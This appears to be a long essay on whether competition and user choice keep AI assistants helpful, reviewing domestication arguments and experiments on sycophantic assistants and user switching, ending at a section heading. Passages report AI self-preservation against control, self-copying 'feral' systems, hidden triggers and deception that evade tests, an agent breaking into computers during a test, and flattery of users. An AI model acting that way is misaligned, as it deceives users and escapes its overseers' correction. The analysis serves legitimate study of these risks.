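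Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient, because breeders kept aggressive dogs from reproducing. In biology, a species counts as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. They consider today's AI systems domesticated by this standard, since people decided what to build, keep and release, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

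They warn that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, because the result depends on what the breeders want. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill.

If competition forced companies to cut corners, they might still breed dangerous systems by accident. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, answers that competition can improve safety when customers demand it. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed helped bankrupt the airline. Boudry also cites nuclear power, which he says became very safe mainly because the public feared radiation.

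Airlines' customers reward safety, but they can easily tell when it is missing because everyone hears about a plane crash. Bad advice from an assistant may go unnoticed even by the person who follows it. Nuclear power is weaker evidence that markets reward safety, because Boudry himself describes its regulation as draconian, and consumers did not make reactors safe by switching to a more careful supplier.

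In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry responds to objections from the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They argue that farmers and breeders selected traits, such as fur colour, that had no effect on human control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, the trait that lets humans control other species. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But he and Friederich noted in their earlier paper that a chess program has no conception of itself or of how it interacts with the world. They also reported that many people expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that do have one. Chess programs are therefore not much of a guide to the agents that worry Müller and his co-authors.

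The three also point out that even if a company wants a docile model, other platforms may choose versions that keep people engaged or evade filters. Boudry still counts this as domestication, with many breeders instead of one. He compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be as addictive as possible, which is harmful but results from human intentions, not blind evolution. The distinction matters for predicting whether AI will seek power, but it matters less to a user who can't stop talking to a chatbot.

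Boudry and Friederich have the stronger argument about today's assistants, because people still control which models get built and released. But their argument supports the view that competition selects systems that please the people choosing them, and such systems need not be kind. Boudry says that companies, regulators and consumers push for obedient and helpful systems, even to the point of sycophancy.

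Dogs are a possible counterexample, since breeding them for friendly behaviour seems to have made them fond of people. However, their wolf ancestors already lived in groups and formed bonds with one another, so breeders could redirect an existing capacity for attachment. Soares and Christiano disagree about whether language models acquire anything similar from human writing.

### When a partner is no longer needed

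Partner choice restrains only those who need to be chosen. Suppose two people can produce one unit of food together, but alone one could produce 0.8 units and the other nothing. The more productive person will refuse any share below 0.8, so her partner can get at most 0.2. If she learns to produce one unit alone, he has nothing to offer her, and partner choice gives her no reason to share anything with him.

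Whether she shares anyway depends on why she shared before. She will stop if she is like Bob, who respects others' interests when it suits his own, but continue if she is like Ann, who never did it for the advantage. But concern like Ann's would no longer attract better partners, so selection would stop favouring it in later generations. Guala's account of early states, whose rulers took far more than an equal share from people who couldn't leave, suggests that people share fairly largely because they depend on partners who could go elsewhere.

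Traits can nevertheless outlast the pressure that produced them. A reader of Boudry's article on the brooms points out that feral dogs, whose ancestors lived with people, are more likely to lick a human than to bite one. They may be more aggressive than pets but are still quite different from wolves. An AI that no longer needed human approval might keep much of the behaviour its developers had selected. How long it did so would depend on what replaced the developers' selection.

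Selfish humans are restrained partly because they need other humans to achieve their goals, but Hendrycks expects AI systems eventually to stop depending on people. At first, AI systems might benefit from including people in their decisions, since varied groups often make better decisions than individuals. Hendrycks thinks this benefit could disappear once AI is better than people at nearly everything. He compares this to a jury, which may judge more accurately than a single expert, but not if it consists of adults and toddlers.

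An assistant can also become hard to leave long before it outperforms people at everything. Hendrycks notes that an AI system built into a company's daily operations is more likely to survive than one that is easy to remove. In biological market terms, the user's outside option has become worse. His example of Internet Explorer suggests that this protection has limits. Microsoft made it necessary for certain websites and prevented users from removing it, but people still abandoned it as it fell behind its rivals. They could leave because better browsers existed and Internet Explorer could not influence their decision.

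AI systems could escape partner choice more drastically by copying themselves without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich call this going feral, and they agree with Hendrycks that blind competition between such systems could be very dangerous. Boudry expects some AI to go feral eventually, by accident or through malice, but doubts that it would be catastrophic. Computer viruses have been in an arms race with antivirus software for decades, and neither side has won for good. He thinks well-behaved AI could help hunt down feral systems. This assumes that feral systems improve slowly enough for defenders to respond.

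An AI might also resist human control without any such evolution. Staying in operation is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system might try to preserve itself. Boudry objects in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that this argument relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. If the argument is right, however, being chosen by users would restrain a system only while it needed their approval.

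If a model behaves differently when it takes a situation to be a test, its good conduct may depend on being observed, as some of the cleaner wrasse's restraint does. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that models are already competent at deception, and that hidden triggers, which are cues that make a model behave differently, can persist despite ordinary safety measures. Tests that don't include the cue may miss the behaviour.

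Boudry notes that they cite no source for this, and thinks it is too early to speak of deception. Language models learn to continue text in ways that fit the context, so if researchers describe a scenario about a rogue AI, a model may produce what fits the story. He adds that developers retrain models that behave deceptively, which puts deception at a disadvantage. Müller and his co-authors worry that imperfect controls will favour whatever evades them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

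Testing can make models more honest overall while making the remaining dishonesty harder to find. Suppose that out of 1,000 versions of a model, 900 are honest, 90 deceive people crudely and 10 do so subtly. Tests remove 90% of the crude deceivers but only 10% of the subtle ones, leaving nine of each. The proportion of deceptive versions falls from 10% to about 2%, but the proportion of deceptive versions that are subtle rises from a tenth to half.

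Commercial success would not show that a developer's agents stay within their limits either, since a developer could attract many customers while its agents sometimes did things nobody had authorised. Such actions would reveal very little about the agents' motives. An agent that broke into another company's computers during a test might be pursuing a high score without regard for anyone else, rather than seeking power or hiding a dislike of people. Good behaviour in ordinary use is equally weak evidence of kindness, because a model trained only to please would often behave the same way.

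## Do users prefer assistants that flatter them?

In experiments, people usually prefer an assistant that takes their side to one that stays neutral or tells them they are wrong. But when researchers made an already agreeable assistant more sycophantic, people liked it slightly less. These findings come from three sets of experiments published in 2026.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 48% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had answered yes. The models sided with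 the poster in 51% of these cases. They also endorsed 47% of statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

Cheng and colleagues summarise these results as AI affirming users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% is close to the average of the three figures and seems to be a gap in percentage points. It can't be a relative increase for the Reddit posts, because the human rate there was zero by design.

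The rates for general advice and harmful actions also leave out replies that took no clear side. The median model explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's action in only 885 of the 3,027 general questions. The rates therefore show which way models lean when they take a side, but little about how often they do. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a letter in *Science*, accepts that no single human baseline is a perfect comparison. People use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, and each role calls for a different amount of agreement.

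Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum in which the community had blamed the poster but OpenAI's GPT-4o had not. Each participant read a reply that either defended or blamed them. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had told the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

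The table gives the estimated effect of the affirming version compared with the disapproving one. All four measures use a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined quarrel, first experiment (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, second experiment (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
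| Rated quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the real conversations, the last figure was a 13% increase. People also trusted the affirming version more. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received disapproving answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones.

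In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants gave the supposed human higher ratings, but the reply changed their view of the quarrel about as much either way.

The experiments compared an assistant that took the user's side with one that took the other side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, explain that the critical version had to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done. They had also deliberately asked participants for ambiguous conflicts. Some participants had presumably behaved reasonably and had good grounds for disliking an assistant that insisted otherwise. This explanation works less well for the imagined quarrels, where most people thought the poster was wrong but participants still rated the response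 defending the poster more highly. However, those participants were judging a stranger's quarrel and had nothing at stake.

The study had no neutral version. One was hard to build because people often took neutral replies as approval.

### Choosing among three assistants

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral assistant in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. All their assistants used the same GPT-4o model. A second pass over each of the neutral assistant's answers removed any remaining validating language. A third assistant challenged users by looking for flaws and contradictions in their reasoning.

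In one experiment, 500 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on and had a three-turn conversation with each of three assistants. The assistants had no descriptive labels and appeared in random order. When asked which assistant they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. The researchers found no sign that the result depended on the topic or on which assistant came first.

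People who chose the sycophantic assistant tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, participants rated the sycophantic assistant well above the neutral one for emotional support and for recognising their strengths, but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives.

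These participants could apparently tell comfort from information, and many wanted comfort. But 45.4% chose one of the other two assistants, and in a real market that would be enough customers for a company whose assistant is more critical of users. The experiment measured first impressions, since participants had at most three turns with each assistant before choosing.

In a longer experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether that impression lasts. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to one of the three assistants or to a control group without one. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, each at least seven turns long. The conversations were about situations in which uncritical support could do harm, such as a user neglecting sleep or thinking of ending a friendship.

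Throughout the three weeks, people who used the sycophantic assistant found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterward than people who used the neutral one. They also felt more understood, and this feeling grew over time even though the assistant kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

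They were, however, less satisfied with their contact with other people, rating it 5.51 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral assistant. They didn't spend less time with others. The researchers' analysis suggests that satisfaction fell because the assistant made people feel almost as well understood as their friends did, so their friends compared less favorably.

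The difference of 0.19 points is small, and the preregistration listed the measure as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds up, it is a downside that users are unlikely to blame on the assistant, because a person who finds her friends a little less satisfying this month can't know how she would have felt after talking to a different assistant.

### Thirty decisions with an agreeable adviser

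Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether people make worse decisions with an ordinary sycophantic assistant than with none, which neither of the groups discussed above did. Their experiment had about 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, such as estimating a tax bill, dividing money between a savings account and an investment fund, and choosing how much to give a stranger. Most of the decisions affected real payments.

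Each person made ten decisions. Before each one, they said which way they were leaning. They then went straight to the decision, or first talked for a few minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic version. The only difference was that the researchers had told the sycophantic one to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

Neither chatbot measurably widened the gap between the choices of people who leaned opposite ways, although sycophancy should widen it if it pushes people further in the direction they already favour. Without a chatbot, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth, even though it mostly raised arguments for whatever the person already favoured. With the more sycophantic version, the gap was only 0.03 standard deviations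 smaller than without a chatbot, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Sycophancy therefore influenced people, but the ordinary chatbot also told them things they had overlooked, which had a larger effect. In tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot reduced their errors by 0.12 standard deviations.

Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers, including economists, psychologists and computer scientists, to predict this result. Most (82.3%) expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further apart. Only six correctly predicted both that the chatbot would bring people closer together and that sycophancy itself would push them further apart.

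After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they would like the same one or a different one for a later decision. The researchers acted on one of these choices for a random 1% of participants, which gave everyone a small reason to answer honestly. On five-point scales, the more sycophantic version scored 0.07 lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment. Participants were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though the evidence for this difference is weak.

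Half the conversations used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2. People rated the newer model 0.18 points higher for usefulness and 0.12 points higher for enjoyment, and were about five percentage points more likely to want to use it again. Switching to the newer model improved ratings roughly three times as much as removing the added sycophancy did. In tasks like these, a company would gain more from a better model than from adjusting how much the model flatters users.

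All 54 other models the researchers tested gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the version participants liked less.

### Why the results seem to disagree

The experiments differ in several ways that could affect how much people like flattery. The middle column describes the experiment in which people chose among three assistants.

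| | Cheng and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative to the sycophantic version | One that disapproves of the user | One neutral and one challenging | One about as sycophantic as existing products |
| Topic | Quarrels | Personal problems | Mainly economic decisions |
| Length | One reply or eight rounds | Three turns with each assistant | Two and a half to four minutes |
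| Reward for deciding well | None | None | Money, in most tasks |
| Whether users could check the advice | Hardly | Hardly | Partly, in tasks with a correct answer |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the first row. Cheng and colleagues checked that their affirming assistant endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was also about as sycophantic as existing products. People preferred the first to a harsher assistant and the second to a more flattering one, so the results don't contradict each other.

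The match is only approximate because one team counted how often the model endorsed an action, while the other compared the number of arguments for and against the user's leaning. A model could score high on one measure and moderately on the other.

The topic may matter too. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that sycophancy may have stronger effects on questions closer to a person's identity. Someone who asks whether she treated her sister badly is partly asking what sort of person she is, while few people's self-respect depends on a forecast of a company's earnings. The ordinary chatbot's influence did not differ significantly between moral and other decisions, but the moral decisions, which included how much of $3 to give away, are a poor substitute for a real quarrel.

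Participants also had different incentives to want good advice. Someone who accepted a flattering but wrong estimate of a tax bill could lose a bonus, while someone who felt vindicated about a quarrel lost nothing in the experiment. The results fit what we would expect if money makes people value information over comfort. But this explanation remains a guess, because no study varied the payment while keeping the topic the same.

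In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, users could sometimes work out that a suggestion was wrong, for example with simplified tax tables. But they rated the chatbot right after deciding, before living with the consequences. In all three sets of experiments, then, ratings reflected how good the advice seemed at the time or soon afterwards.

The length of the interaction explains little of this preference. People preferred the affirming version after a single reply and after eight rounds, and they showed no sign of tiring of it in the three-week experiment.

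Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a chatbot less sycophantic than those on the market, and the other researchers did not test increasing amounts of flattery in answers about personal problems. The existing results therefore can't rule out that people want more validation than they now get when they ask about a quarrel, and less when they ask about taxes.

### How much validation is too much?

The three sets of results are consistent with an assistant's appeal rising with the amount of validation up to a point and then falling. None of them covers the whole range, but an earlier experiment did so for a related quality. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how strongly a model tried to form a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings and sharing supposed details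 about itself.

The researchers varied the model's warmth by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal activity, with a strength from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). In the main experiment, 2,028 British adults talked with one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. Participants found a moderately warm version the most engaging and likeable, and the warmest version put some of them off. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, so typical products were already moderately warm.

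Warmth did not make people rate the model as more helpful. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points. Yet people with warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, and on average this sadness grew over the month. So someone who leaves an assistant only when it stops being enjoyable may stay longer than we would expect from her ratings.

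A friendly assistant can still tell a user that her plan is bad, so warmth differs from validation. The experiment makes it more plausible that appeal peaks at a moderate level of validation, but doesn't establish it. The appeal of warmth may also fade sooner than the appeal of validation. The warm versions' lead shrank within a month, while people who talked with Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic assistant felt increasingly understood.

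Even if appeal does peak, an assistant may help most at a different level of validation. Suppose we measure validation *v* on a scale from 0 to 10. An assistant helps most at *v* = 2, since a little encouragement is useful, and the help lost at any other level is (*v* − 2)². Each extra point of validation is also pleasant and adds 2 to the assistant's appeal. If users notice only a fraction *k* of the lost help, the assistant's appeal is

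2*v* − *k*(*v* − 2)²,

plus a constant. This is highest at *v* = 2 + 1/*k*. If users notice all the lost help, the most appealing assistant has a validation level of 3 and the loss is only 1. If they notice a quarter of it, the most appealing level is 6 and the loss is 16. Appeal falls beyond a certain point in both cases, so finding such a point doesn't show that users are well served there.

In this example, the level of validation users like most is always higher than the level that helps them most, because validation is still pleasant after it stops being useful. The gap is small when users can see what they are losing, as when code fails to run. It is larger for credence qualities, which users cannot easily judge even afterwards, such as whether advice about a quarrel was sound.

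Conlon and Schwardmann's data suggest that the level people liked better may not have been the best for their decisions. On average, 62% of the arguments their ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning. Across tasks and versions, the gap between opposing groups was about 0.011 standard deviations wider for each additional percentage point of supporting arguments. If that relationship held, a chatbot that gave equal numbers of arguments for and against would narrow the gap by about 0.13 standard deviations more than the ordinary one did. This estimate comes from a correlation across tasks, not from a test of a balanced chatbot. People may also disagree about how much to save because they want different things, so a narrower gap is not always an improvement.

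### Users who notice the flattery

Some people find existing assistants too flattering. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. Answers that opened with praise for the question irritated many of these users. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up deliberately suggested weak business ideas, and it approved them all.

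The researchers estimated that about 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy. They found the posts by searching for words related to flattery, so this percentage doesn't measure how many users in general dislike it. The posts do show that some people notice sycophancy and complain about it.

Others on the same forum wanted affirmation, especially people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), which examines why LGBTQ+ people do or don't ask chatbots for personal advice, reports a similar division among its participants. One called chatbots "too pro-me", and another worried that they never questioned a person's behaviour. Others valued the affirmation, often because they lacked comparable support from people. One said the search for affirmation of a trans identity could be long and disheartening, even within the LGBTQ community.

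Affirmation may help someone in that position. Telling a person that there is nothing wrong with being transgender isn't sycophancy, because the affirmation is warranted. The same kind of reply can therefore flatter one user and not another, so any fixed level of validation a company chooses will serve some people badly.

People also tend to complain about obvious flattery. According to Stanford (2026), participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues seemed unable to tell when an assistant was being overly agreeable. This may be because models rarely told users outright that they were right. In one test scenario, a person had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model excused the lie in measured language, replying that the behavior was unconventional but seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship apart from money.

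Conlon and Schwardmann looked separately at flattering language, agreement and the balance of arguments. The balance of arguments best predicted how a conversation affected decisions, and flattering language was the worst predictor. They also cite an experiment by Sun and Wang (2026), in which agreement without flattery increased people's trust in an AI. Complaints about gushing praise may therefore lead companies to remove the flattery but keep the parts of sycophancy that influence users more.

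### An experiment that could decide the matter

The results still have two possible explanations. Users may want about the same moderate amount of validation on every topic, or they may want much more of it on personal matters, where they can't easily judge the advice. To tell which is right, researchers would need to test personal and other questions at several levels of validation, including levels below and above those on the market. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) does part of this by testing four versions of an assistant, from objective to strongly sycophantic, and comparing users' opinions of each with what they think or produce afterwards.

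A decisive experiment would have to run for months and let users switch assistants at any time for free. Researchers could randomly assign real subscribers to versions of one model that differed only in how much they validated the user. They would record switching between versions separately for work that users could check and for personal decisions. Six months later, they would show each user how those decisions had turned out and what the other versions would have advised, and ask which version the user would have wanted.

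If users tended to stay with the version they endorsed in hindsight, even for personal decisions, competition would be rewarding helpfulness rather than appeal. Staying with a more validating version than the one they later endorsed would mean the opposite. If they did so only for personal decisions, that would suggest flattery helps an assistant keep users mainly when they can't check its advice.

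The experiment would need about 16,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance, at the usual 5% significance level, of detecting a difference as small as the one in Conlon and Schwardmann's data. About 65% of their participants wanted the same chatbot again, and the added sycophancy changed this by only 1.5 percentage points. Few universities could recruit that many people for six months. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, so OpenAI could recruit enough people easily, but it would have to keep following them long after it knew which version they liked best.

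## Can users tell which assistant serves them, and do they leave the others?

Outside an experiment, users don't see what other assistants would have advised. They have to learn from experience which assistant serves them best, and then be willing and able to leave the others.

### Learning which partners are generous

People can overlook a better partner even when they see exactly how much each one gives. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, had 975 people play an investment game in three experiments. In each round, a player called the selector received 10 points and could keep them or give them to one of two candidates, who then received 30 points and decided how many to return. Before choosing, the selector could send both candidates a question and read their answers. Afterwards she learned how much each had been willing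 to return, including the one she had turned down.

In the mixed groups, five people and five bots competed for the selectors' points. The bots ran on GPT-4o and were given the rules but no instructions on how to play. Everyone was anonymous and partners changed every round, so selectors could learn about kinds of candidate but not individuals.

In the first experiment, bots returned 19.1 points on average and people 11.4. Bots also wrote messages more than twice as long, so a selector who always picked the longer message would have chosen a bot in 95% of the rounds that offered one. But selectors didn't know who was a bot, and they chose people about as often as bots. They expected 12.8 points from people and 13.7 from bots. According to the researchers' model of how selectors learned, they lowered their expectations of bots when people returned less than expected, and raised their expectations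 of people when bots returned more.

In the second experiment, selectors in some groups saw icons that marked each candidate as a person or a bot. The table shows how often selectors chose a person and how often they chose a bot. In the remaining rounds, they chose neither and kept their points.

| | Chose a person | Chose a bot |
|---|---|---|
| No labels (first experiment) | 45% | 41% |
| Labels, first two rounds | 53% | 36% |
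| Labels, second half of the game | 39% | 54% |

At first, labels made selectors less likely to choose bots, although selectors expected bots to return at least as much as people did. With experience, selectors came to prefer the bots. Telling selectors only that some candidates might be bots, without saying which, did not have this effect. In a third, longer experiment, selectors eventually chose bots more often than people even without labels, but by then many selectors had begun keeping their points instead of trusting anyone.

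Users of AI assistants have labels, since they know whether they are talking to ChatGPT or Claude. But a label helps them learn only if it keeps referring to the same model. If a company sends some questions to a cheaper model under the same name, users can't tell which model gave a bad answer, and they are in the same position as selectors without icons.

A shared label can also weaken the incentive to be generous. In the second experiment, human candidates who were losing out to labelled bots returned less. Anyone who returned more would have borne the whole cost, but everyone in the group would have shared the better reputation. A company doesn't share its brand with rivals, so it keeps the benefit of a good reputation, as Klein and Leffler's argument requires.

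Learning was unusually easy in the game because selectors saw a number for both candidates after every round. Someone who asks an assistant for advice about a quarrel gets no such number and usually doesn't see another assistant's answer. The selectors also chose between bots and people, so the experiment doesn't show how well users can tell competing assistants apart.

### Does better quality win users?

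In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), Jennifer Zou of the company Profound surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Zou recruited them from an online panel in June 2026 and weighted their answers to match the age and education of American AI users. The first column below shows which assistant people use for most kinds of task, and the second shows which they mainly use for coding.

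| | Main assistant overall | Main assistant for coding |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 58% | 39% |
| Gemini | 25% | 15% |
| Claude | 7% | 33% |

Claude's share of coding is nearly five times its overall share. This fits the prediction that choice works best where users can check quality, since a less popular assistant can win over programmers by writing better code.

Another possible explanation is that many programmers use a model through a code editor and may choose the editor more than the model. Recommendations also matter. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people in late 2025, mostly through technology forums and professional networks. On a five-point scale, Claude's users rated word of mouth (3.71) almost as important to their choice as answer quality (3.80). They rated Claude 4.00 for technical tasks, while ChatGPT's users rated ChatGPT 3.65, but only 43 people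 rated Claude, so the difference could be due to chance.

Usage data suggest that programmers don't choose models simply out of brand loyalty. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many companies' models through a single connection. In programming, each new version of Claude took the lead in usage soon after its release, until xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 overtook Claude. The models used for programming were also more capable, on average, than those used in any other category.

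Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, though. Developers of legal applications also adopted new models quickly, while developers of trivia applications did not, although trivia answers are much easier to check. A better model attracts users only if the task is hard enough for the improvement to matter. The strictest test of the prediction would be whether an assistant whose personal advice was better by the same margin would fail to gain users, but nobody has reliable figures on which assistant gives the best advice.

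Use also seems to build trust. Among people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. For ChatGPT, the figures were 54% and 78%. Among people who ranked both, 59% placed Claude above ChatGPT. Zou concludes that less famous companies have to earn trust through use, but acknowledges that people may instead start using assistants they already trust.

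It is also unclear what people can learn about this kind of trust by using an assistant. Zou examined whether users believe a company will handle their information responsibly, but users can't see how the company handles it. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant's maker trains models on their conversations. Some may be judging how a company treats their data by how pleasant its assistant is to talk to.

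### How many people use more than one assistant?

Someone who already uses two assistants can compare them easily and has little to lose by dropping one. Of the 170 people who completed the survey by Awan and colleagues, 82% had used at least two in the past six months. In Zou's broader sample, about 80% had tried a second assistant, but only 43% mainly used different ones for different tasks.

Even these experienced users rated the leading assistants almost equally, with average satisfaction of 3.80 out of 5 for Claude and 3.78 for both ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The assistants may have been about equally good, or users may have been unable to tell which was better. When Awan and colleagues asked what frustrated people most, 38 of 170 answers mentioned invented facts and only five mentioned sycophancy. If so few people name sycophancy as their main complaint, a company is unlikely to lose many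 users over it.

Businesses try alternatives too, but usually keep one favourite. In data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using several models rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Most of these firms still gave more than 90% of their work to a single model. However, the only widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so a firm that also bought Claude elsewhere would look more loyal than it was.

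Fradkin's earlier analysis, *Demand for LLMs* (2025), found that new models on OpenRouter gain users rapidly and level off within weeks. Some of these users are upgrading from an older model made by the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the previous Sonnet model fell by nearly as much as use of the new one rose. Customers also moved between companies, since Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point that year. But switching is easier for OpenRouter's customers, who can change models without changing much else, than for someone with years of conversations in one app.

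### What keeps users from leaving

Suppose a better assistant would save a user ten minutes a week, but switching would take her five hours because she has to transfer her saved information and learn how to get good answers. She would need 30 weeks to recover the time, and by then another assistant might be even better. None of the ten leading models on OpenRouter in December 2025 existed in February of that year.

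Stored memory also makes switching harder. The more an assistant has stored about a user's work and family, the more she has to explain to a new one, even if the new one is better. Rival companies have good reason to make switching easier, and by early 2026 Claude could import memories.

Habit may matter as well. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, people whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.82 among those who had tried another first. Awan and colleagues suggest that people become attached to what they know. The gap could also arise because some people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it had left before the survey, or because people who came from other assistants were harder to please.

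Some users hardly choose. Kaye, in *Five kinds of AI assistant chatbot users, and the emerging chatbot roles*, classed 23% of 1,000 respondents as casual users who want one free tool and take whichever is in front of them. The survey comes from Inflection AI, which sells AI products, so its categories need caution, but Zou's results point the same way. People who mainly used Gemini reported the least difficulty switching but were the least likely to divide their tasks among assistants. Lack of interest in alternatives seems to hold them back more than the difficulty of switching.

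Google and Microsoft can put an assistant inside products that people already use, and employers can buy one for a whole staff. Among people with a paid plan for Microsoft's Copilot, 28% had bought it themselves, compared with 79% for ChatGPT. Copilot's share was about twice as high for work as for personal tasks, as we would expect if many people use it because their employer provides it. An employee who dislikes it can complain, but is in much the same position as a client fish that can reach only one cleaning station. The employer can switch to another assistant, but may care more about price and security than about how well the assistant helps each employee.

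Price can still make people leave. Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 20% said they would switch to a competitor, 22% would choose a cheaper plan and 14% would stop using AI tools. The question was hypothetical, and every customer would notice a price rise. A company that made its answers slightly worse might lose far fewer customers, because the change would be harder to notice.

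### The protests over GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Some users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, calling the new model cold and robotic. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, then removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable.

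Users' posts support this only in part. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) classified 1,482 posts. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment and 13% said the user depended on GPT-4o for work. These figures include the 6% that expressed both, so roughly two thirds expressed neither. Some users had spent a long time learning how to get what they needed from GPT-4o, and a sudden change made that effort worthless. Others objected on principle to losing the choice of model.

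In a much larger collection of about 57,000 posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that 15% concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o and another 15% concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it. Comments in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) show the same mixture. One Japanese user had cried all morning over the loss of a friend, while an English-speaking user complained that the new model contradicted itself. All these posts come from people who cared enough to write, so they don't show how common such feelings were among ChatGPT's users.

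Users can become attached to an assistant that also helps them. Jones (2026), in *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*, describes Chris Smith, a trucking manager who credited his ChatGPT companion with helping him eat better, pay off debt and become a better partner to his girlfriend. Another user, Abbey, considered herself married to her companion. She said it had helped her overcome the trauma of an abusive relationship, but she was working with a therapist to reduce her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight. Both users were grateful, but Abbey's case suggests that gratitude is a poor measure of whether an assistant is good for someone overall.

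Businesses could get GPT-4o through other services, such as Microsoft's Azure, but the protesters wanted it back in ChatGPT. They pressured OpenAI to restore it, which is partner control rather than partner choice. This worked for about six months. OpenAI also said it had built the warmth they liked into its newer models, so the protest may have affected many people who took no part in it. The pressure mainly rewarded familiarity and attachment. OpenAI later retired the model anyway, partly because its potential harms were difficult to limit, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Jones cites.

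### Leaving over a Pentagon contract

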